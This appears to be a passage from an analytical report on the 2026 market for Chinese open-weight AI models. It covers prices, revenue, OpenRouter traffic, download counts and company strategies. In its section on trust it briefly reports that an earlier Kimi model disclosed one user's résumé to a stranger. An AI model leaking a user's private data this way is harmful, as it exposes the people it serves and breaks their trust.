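Taboga explains the leaders' resilience by their complementary assets, grouped under bundling, switching costs, differentiation, trust and private data.

Bundling matters most for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which pair a model with a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. According to Taboga, the combined product earns a larger margin than the model alone. These products also have high switching costs.

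Taboga points to OpenRouter, where closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in mid-2025 and open ones $0.23. Open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens. Moving more of that work to open models could have saved the world's AI customers about $25 billion a year. Taboga attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the trouble of switching. It may also reflect the last 10% of performance, which can be worth a lot on a difficult job. Whatever the reason, it now protects closed models less, since those from the four leading American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026.

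Developers can also differentiate their models by the kinds of material they handle. A call centre that needs a model to listen and speak cannot replace it with one that only reads and writes, even if that one is better at mathematics.

Trust is a particular problem for Chinese developers, because Chinese law can require them to cooperate with state intelligence. Taboga also mentions that an earlier version of Kimi disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. Moonshot has acknowledged that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous. Because K3's weights are open, an American bank can run it on its own machines without sending any data to China. This solves the legal part of the problem, but the model still behaves the same way.

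The leaders can train on private data, including the conversations and corrections they collect from customers. The value of this data depends partly on how much a follower can recover by distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

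Taboga argues that distillation works less well for long tasks. Suppose that at each step a copied model has a small probability ε of departing from what the original would have done. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in a task of *T* steps is

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup>.

If ε, the chance of a departure at each step, is 1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% for a task of ten steps and 63% for one of a hundred. After a departure, the copy has no examples to imitate for the situation it is in, while a model trained by trial and error has practiced recovering from its own mistakes. Leaders can make copying harder still by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning.

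K3 nevertheless came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. If Moonshot used distillation, it must also have done enough other training to avoid the problem. Taboga considers it an open question how long private data will protect the leaders.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

In early July 2026, The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reported that American developers' prices per token were still rising. But Liu's (2026) *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reported that by the end of August, OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and Anthropic had abandoned a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens at the time, more than twice as much as GLM-5.2.

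These changes affected the leaders' cheaper models, where a free substitute should have the most effect. Liu mentions no cut for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Upper-range prices have since fallen a little. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25 in July, and Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20 in October, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half that price. K3.1 Pro cost a third less than K3.

Falling costs could explain some of the cuts, since new chips and better software make the same model cheaper to run. But on Du's estimated trend for economy models, an 80% fall in price would take about two and a half years, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by that much in one step. Either Luna had a large margin, or OpenAI had saved up efficiency gains before passing them on, or it was willing to earn very little on the model. Competition would give OpenAI a reason to cut the price in any of these cases.

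Some of that competition was American. Grok 4.5 cost less than GLM-5.2 to run through the whole test suite, so Luna and Sonnet 5 would have faced a cheap rival even without Chinese releases. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient closed model, shortly after K3. Customers were also trying to spend less. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes companies strictly limiting how much their employees could spend on tokens, which would put pressure on prices whoever the competitors were.

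Chinese competition probably contributed to the summer's price cuts, which came within weeks of K3's release and affected the models that GLM-5.2 could most easily replace. But competition from xAI and Google would produce the same timing and pattern, and no published data separate the two effects. Data on which rivals' models Luna customers switched to, or threatened to switch to, would help, but probably only OpenAI has them.

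Leading Chinese models remain much cheaper than the top American ones. Huxiu's article on Chinese AI finances, *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), gives Artificial Analysis estimates of the cost of a standard task. Most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50, and the best few between $0.50 and $1. The top GPT models cost $1 to $2, and the top Claude models $2 to $4. The gap had been narrowing as American prices fell and Chinese prices rose, and the Chinese figures already include a round of increases earlier in 2026.

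### Who earns the revenue

The Huxiu article summarizes *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), which the American research firm Rhodium Group published on 17 September. Rhodium compared developers by annual recurring revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) explains that the Chinese figures come from different months between March and August 2026.

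| Developer | Annual recurring revenue | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | Closed |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | Closed |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | Mostly closed |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Open and closed |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | Mostly open |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | Open |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Mostly open |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | Open |

The Chinese developers and the video company Kuaishou together have annual revenue of about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $105 billion. ByteDance, the largest of the Chinese companies by revenue, keeps most of its models closed. Without it, the Chinese total is $6.7 billion, or about 6% of the two leaders' revenue.

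The estimates are rough. China Money Network reports that Zhipu told investors its figure was $1.8 billion. The numbers for Alibaba and ByteDance mainly cover sales of model access, so they leave out advertising or shopping revenue that AI may have increased. Alibaba's platform also sells access to models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, according to Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*, so some of its revenue comes from other companies' open releases.

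Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Epoch AI points out that when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue in September counted sales through partners in full, and Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) later lowered it by $20 billion. Counting both companies' revenue Anthropic's way would widen the gap with China.

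The revenue gap has not grown much in relative terms. The investor Tunguz gives 2025 revenue of $22 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic and $1.8 billion for Chinese developers, a ratio of twelve to one. Both groups appear to have grown about five- or sixfold since then, though this compares a full year's revenue with an annualized month. Some followers grew much faster, such as Zhipu, which went from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August.

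Followers' revenue can greatly understate how much revenue leaders lose, because followers charge less. Quartz (2026) cites an OpenRouter analyst who said open Chinese models were 60 to 90% cheaper than the top American ones. If a company that spends $10 million a year on Claude moved to an open-weight model that cost 80% less for the same work, Anthropic would lose $10 million, the new supplier would gain $2 million, and the customer would save $8 million.

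### Where the money goes when the weights are free

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 Flash shows how quickly hosts can take over the sale of an open-weight model. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu put the model on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights at the same time. Other hosts began selling it within hours, and twelve did so after a day. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. Use of the model had risen by 17%, but Zhipu's share of that use had fallen from 88% to 22% and its own daily volume by 70%. These figures come from an Epoch AI study of Chinese developers' income, which Zhang summarizes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*

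The case closely follows the theory of competition among hosts, and the company that published the model was the first to lose revenue. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, with the rest going to other companies. Estimates of DeepSeek's revenue range from Rhodium's $0.5 billion to Epoch AI's $1 billion. If the 8% applies to all of it, customers spend some $6 billion to $12 billion a year on DeepSeek's models. Even the upper figure is about an eighth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

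Cloud companies that host Chinese open-weight models usually pay the developer no licence fee, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Use of a Chinese model can therefore grow much faster than its developer's income. Moonshot is trying to collect more through its K3 licence. Zhang reports that the company has sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, though it is legally uncertain whether model weights can be copyrighted.

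A developer can still profit from a model after publishing its weights. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of 70 to 80% on access to its V4 models. DeepSeek can run them more cheaply than most hosts, so it can profit at prices that barely cover another company's costs. Zhipu's margin on API sales was lower, at about 25% in the first half of 2026.

Thirteen Chinese companies surveyed by Rhodium will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and Chinese developers' revenue covers less than 8% of that amount (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Low prices therefore put financial pressure on the followers too, and they depend on investors or other businesses to pay for their next models.

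### The leaders' revenue and valuations by December 2026

Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $40 billion by May, according to a Caixin article that Global Neighbours republished. Four months later, after the releases of GLM-5.2 and K3, Rhodium estimated it at $65 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its growth then seems to have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly.

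In July, Axios warned in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that the leaders' valuations depended on frontier AI remaining scarce. One investor expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' requests. Four months later Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in the spring, went public at $83 a share. The shares closed their first day up 17%, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, and the company was worth roughly $2.2 trillion.

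The rise shows that investors still expected very large profits after a summer of strong Chinese releases. Anthropic's own models also improved a great deal over the same months, so the releases may still have affected its value.

Investors have valued some followers even more highly relative to their revenue. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, or 50 times its annual recurring revenue. Rhodium puts DeepSeek's multiple at 163, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. These valuations make sense only if the followers can eventually earn income from the use of their models. So far, most of that income has gone to other companies.

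### Whether the releases cut the leaders' revenue

The leaders' total revenue has grown about fivefold since 2025, while Chinese open-weight models became cheaper, better and much more widely used. Some customers have left, including the startup Lindy, but growth elsewhere outweighed the losses.

The releases more likely slowed the growth. OpenAI now has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue as before the price cut, and customers that use open-weight models for easy work would otherwise have bought at least some of it from a leader. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody can observe what OpenAI and Anthropic would have earned without R1, GLM-5.2 and K3. OpenAI's stall in the autumn could be a sign of the effect, but OpenAI could equally have lost business to Anthropic.

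Some revenue has clearly moved, mostly from the developers of open-weight models to the companies that host them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can collect part of it while also selling closed models, so revenue that OpenAI or Anthropic loses may stay within the American industry. Much of the revenue in China was never available to Anthropic, which does not offer its services there. When a customer pays less for the same work, no company receives the difference.

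The leaders' position could still change quickly. According to Huxiu, 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses comes from the top 1% of those customers. Customers of that size have the lowest switching costs per job and can afford the engineers to move their easy work to an open-weight model and keep a closed one for the rest.

Rhodium estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 65%, which means Anthropic charges nearly three times what it costs to run its models. If competition from open-weight models forces Anthropic to cut prices, its margin should shrink before its revenue does, because revenue can still grow if it sells many more tokens.

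## Usage data: downloads, derivative models and traffic

Revenue figures leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model without paying its developer, so researchers estimate how widely open-weight models are used by counting downloads, derivative models and the tokens that pass through marketplaces, and by surveying developers. Chinese open-weight models look dominant on some of these measures and much less so on others, mainly because each one counts something different.

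### What a download counts

In an August 2026 report on open models, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models from its site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Qwen thus had about five times as many downloads on the site as Google. Alibaba gives a total of more than 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes that total as six months of downloads, while CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, describes it as a running total for all platforms, including Alibaba's own ModelScope. Either way, it is not comparable with Hugging Face's figures for Google and Meta.

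A download is one fetch of a model's files, often with no person involved. One of the most downloaded models is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare meanings. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that it had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but that only 5,156 users had ever liked it. Most of those downloads probably come from automated systems that fetch the model again whenever they start on a fresh machine. A company that starts 500 such machines a day would add 3,500 downloads a week, even if the model gained no new users.

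Different ways of counting therefore give very different totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. The August report gives almost as many for Qwen alone in part of one year. Growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the older dataset probably leaves out many repeated fetches. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts all Chinese models at roughly 1.2 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, which is also well below Hugging Face's figure for Qwen alone. It shows the same trend, though, with Chinese models overtaking American ones by August 2025 and leading by more than 400 million downloads by March 2026.

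Most downloads are of models too small to compete with Claude or GPT. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. None of the 25 models downloaded most in 2026 was published that year, and 13 were published in 2022. Models with more than 70 billion parameters made up 3% of all downloads in 2026, but 88% of Moonshot's and nearly all of MiniMax's. Moonshot looks negligible next to Qwen by downloads, although its Kimi K3 model competes much more directly with the leaders' best models.

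Download counts can also understate the use of a large model. A cloud company may download K3 once and then sell access to thousands of customers.

Counts by uploader also miscredit downloads of copies that someone other than the developer has compressed or adapted. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) credited each language model's downloads, including those of copies, to its original developer. On that basis, Qwen's share rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026. In September 2026, copies on other accounts made up 38% of Qwen's downloads, 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's. AI systems write and check The Stochastic Parrot's articles, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the rise is consistent with the other counts.

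### Counting derivative models

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a file, so derivatives are better evidence that developers have chosen to build on a model. Qwen leads here too. The August report, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000.

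The difference probably comes from what each side counts as a derivative. A developer who publishes a model on Hugging Face can name the model it was built on and attach descriptive tags. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives both counts for mid-2025.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Qwen total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mid-2025 | Models using Qwen as their base | Over 113,000 |
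| Hugging Face | Mid-2025 | Models tagged "Qwen" | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | Qwen-based models | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Derivatives, by its own count | Over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face | November 2026 | Qwen-based models | Over 170,000 |

In mid-2025, the count by tag was about 1.8 times the count by base model. At the same ratio, there would be about 270,000 tagged models in August 2026, and derivatives on ModelScope could make up the rest of Alibaba's figure. A tag is weaker evidence of reuse than a listed base model, because a model can be tagged Qwen for other reasons, such as being trained on Qwen's outputs.

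Even the stricter count includes many routine conversions. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers, and converting a model to it usually compresses the weights without further training. Hugging Face found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and Qwen had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If all of them count as derivatives, they make up almost a fifth of the total.

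Most derivatives probably have few users, since 85.6% of all models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. But some conversions are very popular. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, more than five times as often as those of Llama. Volunteers and small companies have in effect done much of Alibaba's distribution for it. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of all downloads had risen from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

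A few derivative models matter more than thousands of conversions. Cursor, the American maker of a popular programming tool, built its Composer model by further training a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adapted from Chinese models, though many of these were conversions by Nvidia and AMD for their own chips.

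Researchers also prefer models they can inspect and alter. In the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one, according to 凤凰网. Researchers' preference is weak evidence of what businesses pay for.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring commercial use, because its customers send real work to models and mostly pay by the token. Taboga compares the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with all other models on the marketplace. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

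| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | Four US developers' closed models (trillion) | Everything else (trillion) | Closed models' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The closed models' traffic grew 39-fold in eighteen months, but all other traffic grew about 236-fold, so the closed models' share fell by almost two-thirds. This could have happened without any customer leaving the closed models, because their share falls whenever their traffic grows more slowly than the total.

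Nearly all of the fall in closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic came in the first half of 2026. In the year after DeepSeek released R1, traffic to closed models and to other models grew at almost the same rate, and the closed share fell by only two percentage points. Over the next six months, closed traffic nearly tripled, while traffic to other models grew more than fifteenfold. The mass move to other models came a year after R1, when followers had released much stronger models for programming and long tasks.

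"Everything else" includes Chinese open-weight models, American and European ones (among them the four leaders' own), and closed models from companies outside the four. Other figures suggest that Chinese open-weight models make up most of it. In June 2026, Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to an open or closed model. A month later, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios. In August, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models in the top ten, seven of them Chinese.

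Counting tokens inflates the traffic of models that use more of them for the same work. Kimi K3 wrote about twice as many tokens as the median model on the Artificial Analysis tests, so it would show about twice that model's traffic for the same work. Counting requests avoids this problem because each request counts once, however long the answer. Google led on requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026. DeepSeek's weekly requests had grown 12.6-fold in about a year, and Google's had grown threefold. On this measure too, the follower gained share while the leader's use kept rising.

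Some of the new traffic also does not represent lost sales. If the four developers had kept their 62% share in July, they would have handled 36 trillion tokens a week instead of 13, but many customers would not have sent so much work at the leaders' prices. A company may have an AI agent check every file in its archive for $50 but not for $500.

OpenRouter's biggest limitation is that it handled just under 1% of the market for model access in 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Large companies that use Claude often have contracts with Anthropic or a cloud provider, and their tokens never pass through OpenRouter. Neither do those of ChatGPT and Claude subscribers. If closed models' share fell by 39 percentage points on OpenRouter and did not change anywhere else, it would fall by less than half a point across the whole market.

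Customers missing from OpenRouter's data probably also differ from those in it. People choose OpenRouter largely because it makes switching between models easy, so they are among the most likely to switch. But the data also miss much open-weight use, including by companies that run models on their own machines and customers who buy directly from DeepSeek or a Chinese cloud platform. Nobody has a comparable count for the whole market. The leaders' revenue growth suggests that at least their direct customers were buying much more in 2026 than in 2025.

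### Why customers stayed with closed models in 2025

Taboga's figures for mid-2025 come from Nagle and Yue, who combined OpenRouter's prices and traffic from May to September with scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens but more than 95% of the revenue, because they cost about six times as much as open ones.

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open model. Suppose a closed model costs $5 per million tokens and scores 70, while an open one costs $1 and scores 72. On price and score alone, customers have no reason to choose the closed model. The study calculated how much customers would save by switching from such closed models to the better and cheaper open ones. On OpenRouter alone, they would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in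 2025, or 57 to 80% of all customer spending there.

To estimate savings for the whole market, the study scaled up the OpenRouter result using three estimates of market size, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. The $25 billion a year that Taboga cites is the study's preferred estimate, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Replacing the open models already in use with closed ones would have cost customers only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more. Customers were therefore getting at most about a twentieth of the savings that open models seemed to offer.

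Customers may have had good reasons to pay more. Nagle and Yue mention switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but do not measure these separately. In the formula *p* ≤ *h* + *q* + *s*, the study measures prices and part of the quality difference, *q*, so the gap between them includes every other factor. Some of that gap is probably quality that the tests missed, since open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. Extrapolating from less than 1% of the market adds uncertainty, especially since the rest includes customers who are much less free to switch.

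A year later, customers on OpenRouter seemed far less attached to closed models. Nagle and Yue's results and Taboga's July figures are not directly comparable, but the change is too large to be explained by different definitions. The main barrier to switching may have been the year customers needed to test new models and gain confidence in them. Or the followers' 2026 models may have been the first that could do the work customers wanted. Many of the customers may also have been new, with nothing to switch from. Data on individual customers over time would distinguish these explanations.

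The leaders' share of spending has probably fallen much less than their share of tokens. With 80% of tokens at six times the price, closed models would earn

0.80 × 6 / (0.80 × 6 + 0.20) = 96% of revenue,

which matches what Nagle and Yue found. With 23% of tokens and the same price ratio, they would still earn 64%. This is only a rough guide, because prices have changed since 2025 and some of the other 77% is closed as well. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use and 4% of revenue.

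### What developers and companies report

Surveys can include people whose traffic never passes through a marketplace. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. In Greater China and the rest of East Asia, 89% used open models.

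More of the developers surveyed used open models than closed ones, but slightly fewer had an open model in production, meaning in a product or system that was in service. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying these rates by the share of developers who used each type gives about 40% of all developers surveyed with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one.

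The gap is widest at large companies. Among professional developers at businesses with 2 to 50 employees, 54% of those using closed models had one in production, about the same as for open models. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, the figure for closed models was 73%, while for open models it never rose above 57%. SlashData argues that money and expertise cannot be the main obstacle, since large companies have more of both. A possible reason is that large companies have stricter requirements for security and support, which closed developers and their cloud partners already know how to meet.

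When Mozilla asked developers about difficulties with open models, 27% mentioned the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% complex deployment. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Developers who had given up on open models were particularly likely to mention operational problems. Most of these complaints are about work that providers of closed models include in their price.

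The survey is a limited measure of competition with the leaders. It counts a developer who tries a small Qwen model once a week the same as one who sends Claude a billion tokens a day. "Open models" covers Llama, Gemma and Mistral as well as Chinese models. Developers building AI into applications may also behave quite differently from companies that buy subscriptions for office staff.

Few companies have publicly described a complete switch from closed to open-weight models. The clearest case is Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla says that Microsoft and Uber are rethinking their dependence on paid, closed AI tools as the bills grow, though that is not yet a switch. Cursor replaced part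 of what it bought from the leading AI companies with its own model, Composer. A Chinese developer trained the model Composer is based on, which Cursor's customers may not know.

The surveys and company examples suggest that most businesses are adding open models to what they already use. That fits the theory that customers will move their easy work first, and it helps explain how the leaders lost so much of their share on OpenRouter while their revenue kept growing.

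### Whether adoption lasts

An open release that earns little at first could still bring a Chinese follower lasting benefits if developers become attached to its model. Several analysts think developers have already become attached to Qwen. Rai describes a cycle in which more developers produce more derivative versions, which attract more developers. In its August report, Hugging Face calls Qwen part of the "default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, thinks a family of models covering every size is more likely to become a standard than a single frontier model, because developers can start with a small version and move to a larger one without leaving the family.

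In December 2025, five small Qwen3 models had more downloads than all the models Interconnects tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Interconnects expected rivals to need a year or more to undo that lead.

Developers' decisions also suggest that they expect adoption to last. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to estimate the costs and benefits of openness that would best explain developers' choices about how open to be. The estimated short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so developers must have been counting on later gains, though they could be wrong to expect them.

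The opposite view is that little locks customers in. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel contrasts AI models with operating systems. Moving a program from Windows to Linux, or an app from the iPhone to Android, meant rewriting nearly everything. AI models take instructions in ordinary language, so a developer using a service like OpenRouter can often switch models by changing one setting in the code, and the same prompt will still work.

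Changing the setting is the easy part, however. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and a company has to test the new model before it trusts it with customers. How much else it has to redo depends on how it uses the model:

| Use of the model | What a switch requires |
|---|---|
| Simple requests through an API | Changing a setting and checking a sample of answers |
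| An agent with tools and permissions | New tests, adjusted prompts and a review of what the agent may do |
| A derivative trained on the company's data | Repeating the training on the new model, then testing it |
| An embedding model behind a search system | Converting every stored document again |

The difficulty of replacing an embedding model helps explain why so many of the most downloaded models date from 2022. Two embedding models turn the same sentence into different lists of numbers, and a search system cannot compare one model's lists with the other's. A company with 50 million documents would therefore have to process them all again to get slightly better search results. A derivative is easier to replace because the company still has its training data and can reuse it on a newer model.

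Tools do less to keep users with one model family than one would expect from the size of Qwen's following. The software that runs GGUF files works with Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and hosts offer many models through nearly identical APIs, which makes it easier both to adopt Qwen and to switch away from it.

Llama was once the obvious choice for developers who wanted an open model, and it had a large collection of derivatives and tools. By The Stochastic Parrot's count, Meta's share of language-model downloads has since fallen from 30% to about 5%. But from September 2025 to September 2026, Meta's monthly downloads fell by only 19%, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, while total downloads nearly tripled. Most systems already built on Llama seem to have kept using it, while developers starting new projects chose something else.

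China's Tencent was one of the first large companies to put DeepSeek's R1 into its consumer products. In May 2025 it began releasing more open models of its own, and by July 2026 it had one of the five most used models on OpenRouter. Hugging Face says Xiaomi, Meituan and the video site Bilibili also moved from using other companies' models to training their own. For these companies, adopting an open model was partly a way to learn what they wanted to build themselves.

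Qwen's position is therefore strong but depends on Alibaba continuing to release good models. American and European developers have begun to compete again in the smaller model sizes, where Qwen has most of its users. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, both with about 30 billion parameters, came out within a day of each other in August 2026. By the end of November they had 1.25 million and 2.44 million downloads respectively, according to 凤凰网. Both figures are a tiny fraction of Qwen's.

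Qwen's permissive licence lets a company keep using the model for years without becoming an Alibaba customer. Alibaba gains most when that company also rents computing from it, and Rai reports that Alibaba offers Qwen to business customers through its cloud platform in Southeast Asia and Africa.

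## Company case histories: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta

A company that gives away its models needs another way to pay for the next ones, and so far most of the money has come from founders, parent businesses and investors. At the end of 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing the weights of their strongest models. Alibaba and Meta had attracted developers with free models, but both had begun to keep some of their best ones closed.

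### DeepSeek: from a hedge fund to outside investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded its early models mainly through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). The models were cheap by the standards of frontier AI. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for R1's base model. The reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason by trial and error cost about another $294,000 in computing, according to a later peer-reviewed account that Taboga cites.

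DeepSeek gave away more as it became better known. It dropped the commercial restrictions in its earlier licences when it released R1. In February 2025 it published several software components it uses to train and run its models, which helped other companies host the models efficiently.

It is less clear what DeepSeek hoped to sell. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) talked to Chinese developers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, they described DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. They thought its valuation rested on its reputation as a national champion and an expectation of long-term state support. Most customers use its models through other hosts, so its revenue is small.

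By mid-2026, that income and the hedge fund were no longer enough. Rising computing costs made DeepSeek rethink its long resistance to outside capital, according to *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026). In June it closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*).

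A luggage maker provided some of the best public evidence of the price. Anhui Korrun told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake. Dividing one by the other gives a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company, or roughly US$52 billion. (The figure in the headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) is in Singapore dollars.)

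In August DeepSeek was close to completing a second round of about the same size, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan. The battery maker CATL was among the returning investors, and state investment funds from the city of Hefei were in talks to join. If the round closed as planned, DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in three months, 15 to 30 times its annual revenue. At the valuations of the two rounds, their investors would own roughly a fifth of the company, so Liang could probably still decide whether to publish its models.

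The money is mainly for chips and staff. DeepSeek plans to add about one gigawatt of computing capacity, which would use as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. It has also raised its API prices. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), it has hired a bank to prepare a share listing in Shanghai, on an exchange that accepts unprofitable companies. The listing could happen in 2027.

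None of this had changed DeepSeek's release policy by the end of 2026. In April, when Alibaba was closing its top models, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in the Taipei Times that DeepSeek's next release would show whether it meant to stay open. DeepSeek then published V4 and V4.1-Flash, and Graylin and colleagues reported that it intended to remain open-weight.

### Alibaba: free models as a route to cloud sales

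Alibaba could fund Qwen from its shopping and cloud businesses, and cloud computing was an obvious complement to the models. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who ran open Qwen models on their own machines would also need cloud computing once their products launched. Alibaba Cloud's revenue from AI products grew by more than 100% a year for nine consecutive quarters. This growth is consistent with Wu's argument, but it doesn't show how much Qwen contributed, because demand for AI was rising everywhere.

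In September 2025 Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights, the first time it had withheld the weights of a major model. The following spring, it released an image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus within three days, all only through its API. Alibaba had released versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its WAN video models under permissive licences, and they had more than 30 million downloads combined, but it has sold later versions only as a service.

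Alibaba said it would continue to publish models in "developer-friendly sizes". In the Qwen3.6 generation, it released the weights of versions with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters but not those of the stronger Plus and Max versions. Qwen3.7-Max, also closed, was the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. The article also says Alibaba had begun charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code, after changes in the Qwen team's leadership.

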